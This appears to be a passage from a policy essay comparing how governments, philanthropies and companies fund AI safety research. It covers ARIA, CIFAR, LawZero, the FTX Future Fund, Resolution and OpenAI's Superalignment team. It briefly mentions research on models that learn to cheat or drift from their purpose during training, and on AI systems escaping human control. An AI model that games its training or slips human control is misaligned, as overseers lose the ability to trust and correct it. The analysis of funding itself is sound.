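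The £18 million went to mathematical tools for proving things about software, hardware and physical systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Teams work in eight-week cycles to build software with machine-checked proofs of security, and a red team then attacks the result. Dalrymple said that feedback comes faster in information technology and that AI was making sophisticated attacks available to more people. He also cited DARPA's HACMS programme, whose founding manager, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

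Critics of security-justified funding predict this kind of move towards urgent, adversarial problems, but ARIA is a civilian agency and made it because AI was advancing quickly. ARIA also kept some long-run work, and is still paying mathematicians to find a common language for systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. That language could be useful for problems well beyond cybersecurity.

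### Canada pays for trust and sovereignty

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and gave C$27 million to the research organisation CIFAR to run a grant programme for it. The main reason was economic. Many Canadian businesses were not adopting AI because they doubted it was safe, and the government feared they would become less competitive.

Funding justified by something other than security does not automatically favour distant questions. Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would start with current and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and bias, and leave the possible threat to human survival for later. Most of the first grants were for C$100,000 and lasted up to a year, although networks of researchers could get up to C$700,000 over two or three years.

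The programme has since moved closer to long-run research. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that it spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025 and that its aims now include preventing the loss of human control over AI. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four further projects under the British-led Alignment Project. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that its two researchers will each receive C$165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another. One is studying how models learn to cheat or drift from their original purpose during training. So a British institute focused on security led a Canadian programme with economic aims to fund alignment.

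In June 2026 the government pledged another C$50 million for the Canadian institute (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). Security then became a reason for funding it too. On 3 December, days after an AI-enabled attack on government systems, the AI minister announced C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

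In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised a far larger sum, up to C$300 million, to a single organisation. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is trying to build an AI system that has no goals of its own. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). In LawZero's announcement (2026), ministers from both countries spoke of safety and of "sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Sovereignty is a borderline security justification, since it involves competition between countries but no particular enemy.

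LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that markets and governments cannot put pressure on it, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Accepting this much money from two governments will test its independence. Ministers who paid for a national AI system may lose patience with research that only shows why one is hard to make safe.

### Depending on one donor

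The FTX Future Fund shows how suddenly philanthropic money can disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund with several colleagues in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including by making AI safer. They hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and had committed more than that by the summer. In November, less than nine months after the launch, FTX collapsed amid fraud and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

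The risk came from the donor's business rather than from any change in AI safety, and researchers could hardly have judged it. Some who had already received money also faced the possibility that FTX's creditors would want it back. Open Philanthropy partly replaced the donor by inviting stranded grantees to apply for help.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is now the only funder of Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving co-founded. Resolution has a grant of $160 million, eight times what NSF planned to spend on its whole safety programme. The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The announcement gives no end date.

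The condition makes sense for a donor that does not want to pay for unfilled positions. But it also gives Resolution a reason to grow quickly, and a larger organisation is harder to rescue. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally do, and it expects to need still more people or computing power later. If Coefficient Giving left, few other donors could cover the cost.

A single donor can also shape what researchers study without giving instructions, because researchers know whom they must persuade next time. One donor's influence can also extend further than it seems. Coefficient Giving supports Resolution, supported the Center for a New American Security's paper on misalignment and defence and, under its old name, helped to pay for the NSF programme. If it changed its mind, that could affect civilian, philanthropic and security-minded work at once.

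Resolution wants a mixture of funders once it has shown results. Schmidt Sciences might fund this kind of work, since its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes research on overseeing AI systems whose answers people cannot check directly. Resolution also expects large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but much of their wealth would depend on the success of AI companies. A fall in AI share prices could then shrink several donors' budgets at once, as FTX's collapse shrank one donor's budget.

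### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its stated reason was that such systems might arrive within the decade and could be extremely dangerous. Few sponsors have committed so explicitly to long-run research.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. This was less than promising a fifth of the company's computing power each year. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would equal 2% of it.

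The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the share of computing power it was promised. OpenAI said that spreading the researchers across the company would help it meet its safety goals.

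A promise of computing power for safety research is hard to keep, because the same chips can train or run a product that earns money now. A company can't easily take back money it has given to an outside body, so OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is better protected, though it is tiny compared with what the company spends on AI. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also joined several philanthropies in setting up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers.

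The team's members fared better than the team itself. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Competition between AI companies may have deprived the team of computing power, but it also meant that other employers wanted its members.

### One word in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises money for AI *anquan* could mean protection from hackers, control of political content or research on misaligned systems. This makes it hard to say whether a Chinese programme is security-justified, because its stated reason may not distinguish safety from security.

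China's official AI *anquan* governance framework of 2024 mentioned the danger that future systems could escape human control. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published research on such dangers, and in July 2025 it and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a network as their counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

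This establishes that state-backed researchers work on advanced risks, but not how much the state pays for such work or how long it has promised to keep paying. Without budgets that separate alignment from content control and cybersecurity, the Chinese case can't show whether a broader idea of security would sustain long-run research better.

### Comparing the funders

| Funder or programme | Duration | Direction | Openness | People | Succession |
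|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's 2023 programme | Partly: two rounds, with grants of up to four years | Unknown for the projects; NSF later turned to security | Mostly: applicants had to plan how to share data | Unknown | Partly: AI Forge covers some of the subjects |
| ARIA | Too early: due to end in 2027 | Partly: theory continued, but applications moved to cybersecurity | Mostly: the tools are open source, but some applications may not be | Unknown | Unknown |
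| CIFAR | Too early: began in late 2024 | Yes: it moved closer to long-run questions | Mostly: results are generally public | Unknown | Not yet needed |
| LawZero's government funding | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early | Not yet needed |
| FTX Future Fund | No: under nine months | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: Open Philanthropy considered stranded grantees |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Too early | Too early | Too early | Yes so far: it hired established alignment researchers | Not yet: there is one funder |
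| OpenAI's Superalignment team | No: ten months | No: the team was split up | Partly: it published some research | Yes for its two leaders | Partly: Anthropic hired Leike for similar work |
| Chinese state support | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: some research is public | Unknown | Unknown |

The two fairest comparisons give opposite results. NSF offered longer grants before it adopted a security justification than after. In Britain, AISI chose theorists for its alignment grants after putting "security" in its name, while ARIA, which has no security mission, moved towards proving that software can resist hackers. The two sides of each comparison also differ in budget, leadership and timing, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of the security justification.

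The cases are also a skewed sample. FTX and Superalignment are famous because they ended badly, while a small foundation that paid three theorists for ten years would attract little attention. Among earlier security programmes, those that survived left the fullest records, so failures are probably underrepresented. Comparing the number of failures in each group would therefore make security funding look more durable than it is.

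The evidence shows that a non-security justification does not guarantee long-term funding. It cannot show that security-justified funding lasts longer, because concern about AI has been growing throughout these programmes and no sponsor has yet had to defend its spending after concern faded. The next few years will at least show who replaces a sponsor whose funding ends on schedule. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and the last grants from NSF's 2023 programme could run out the following year.
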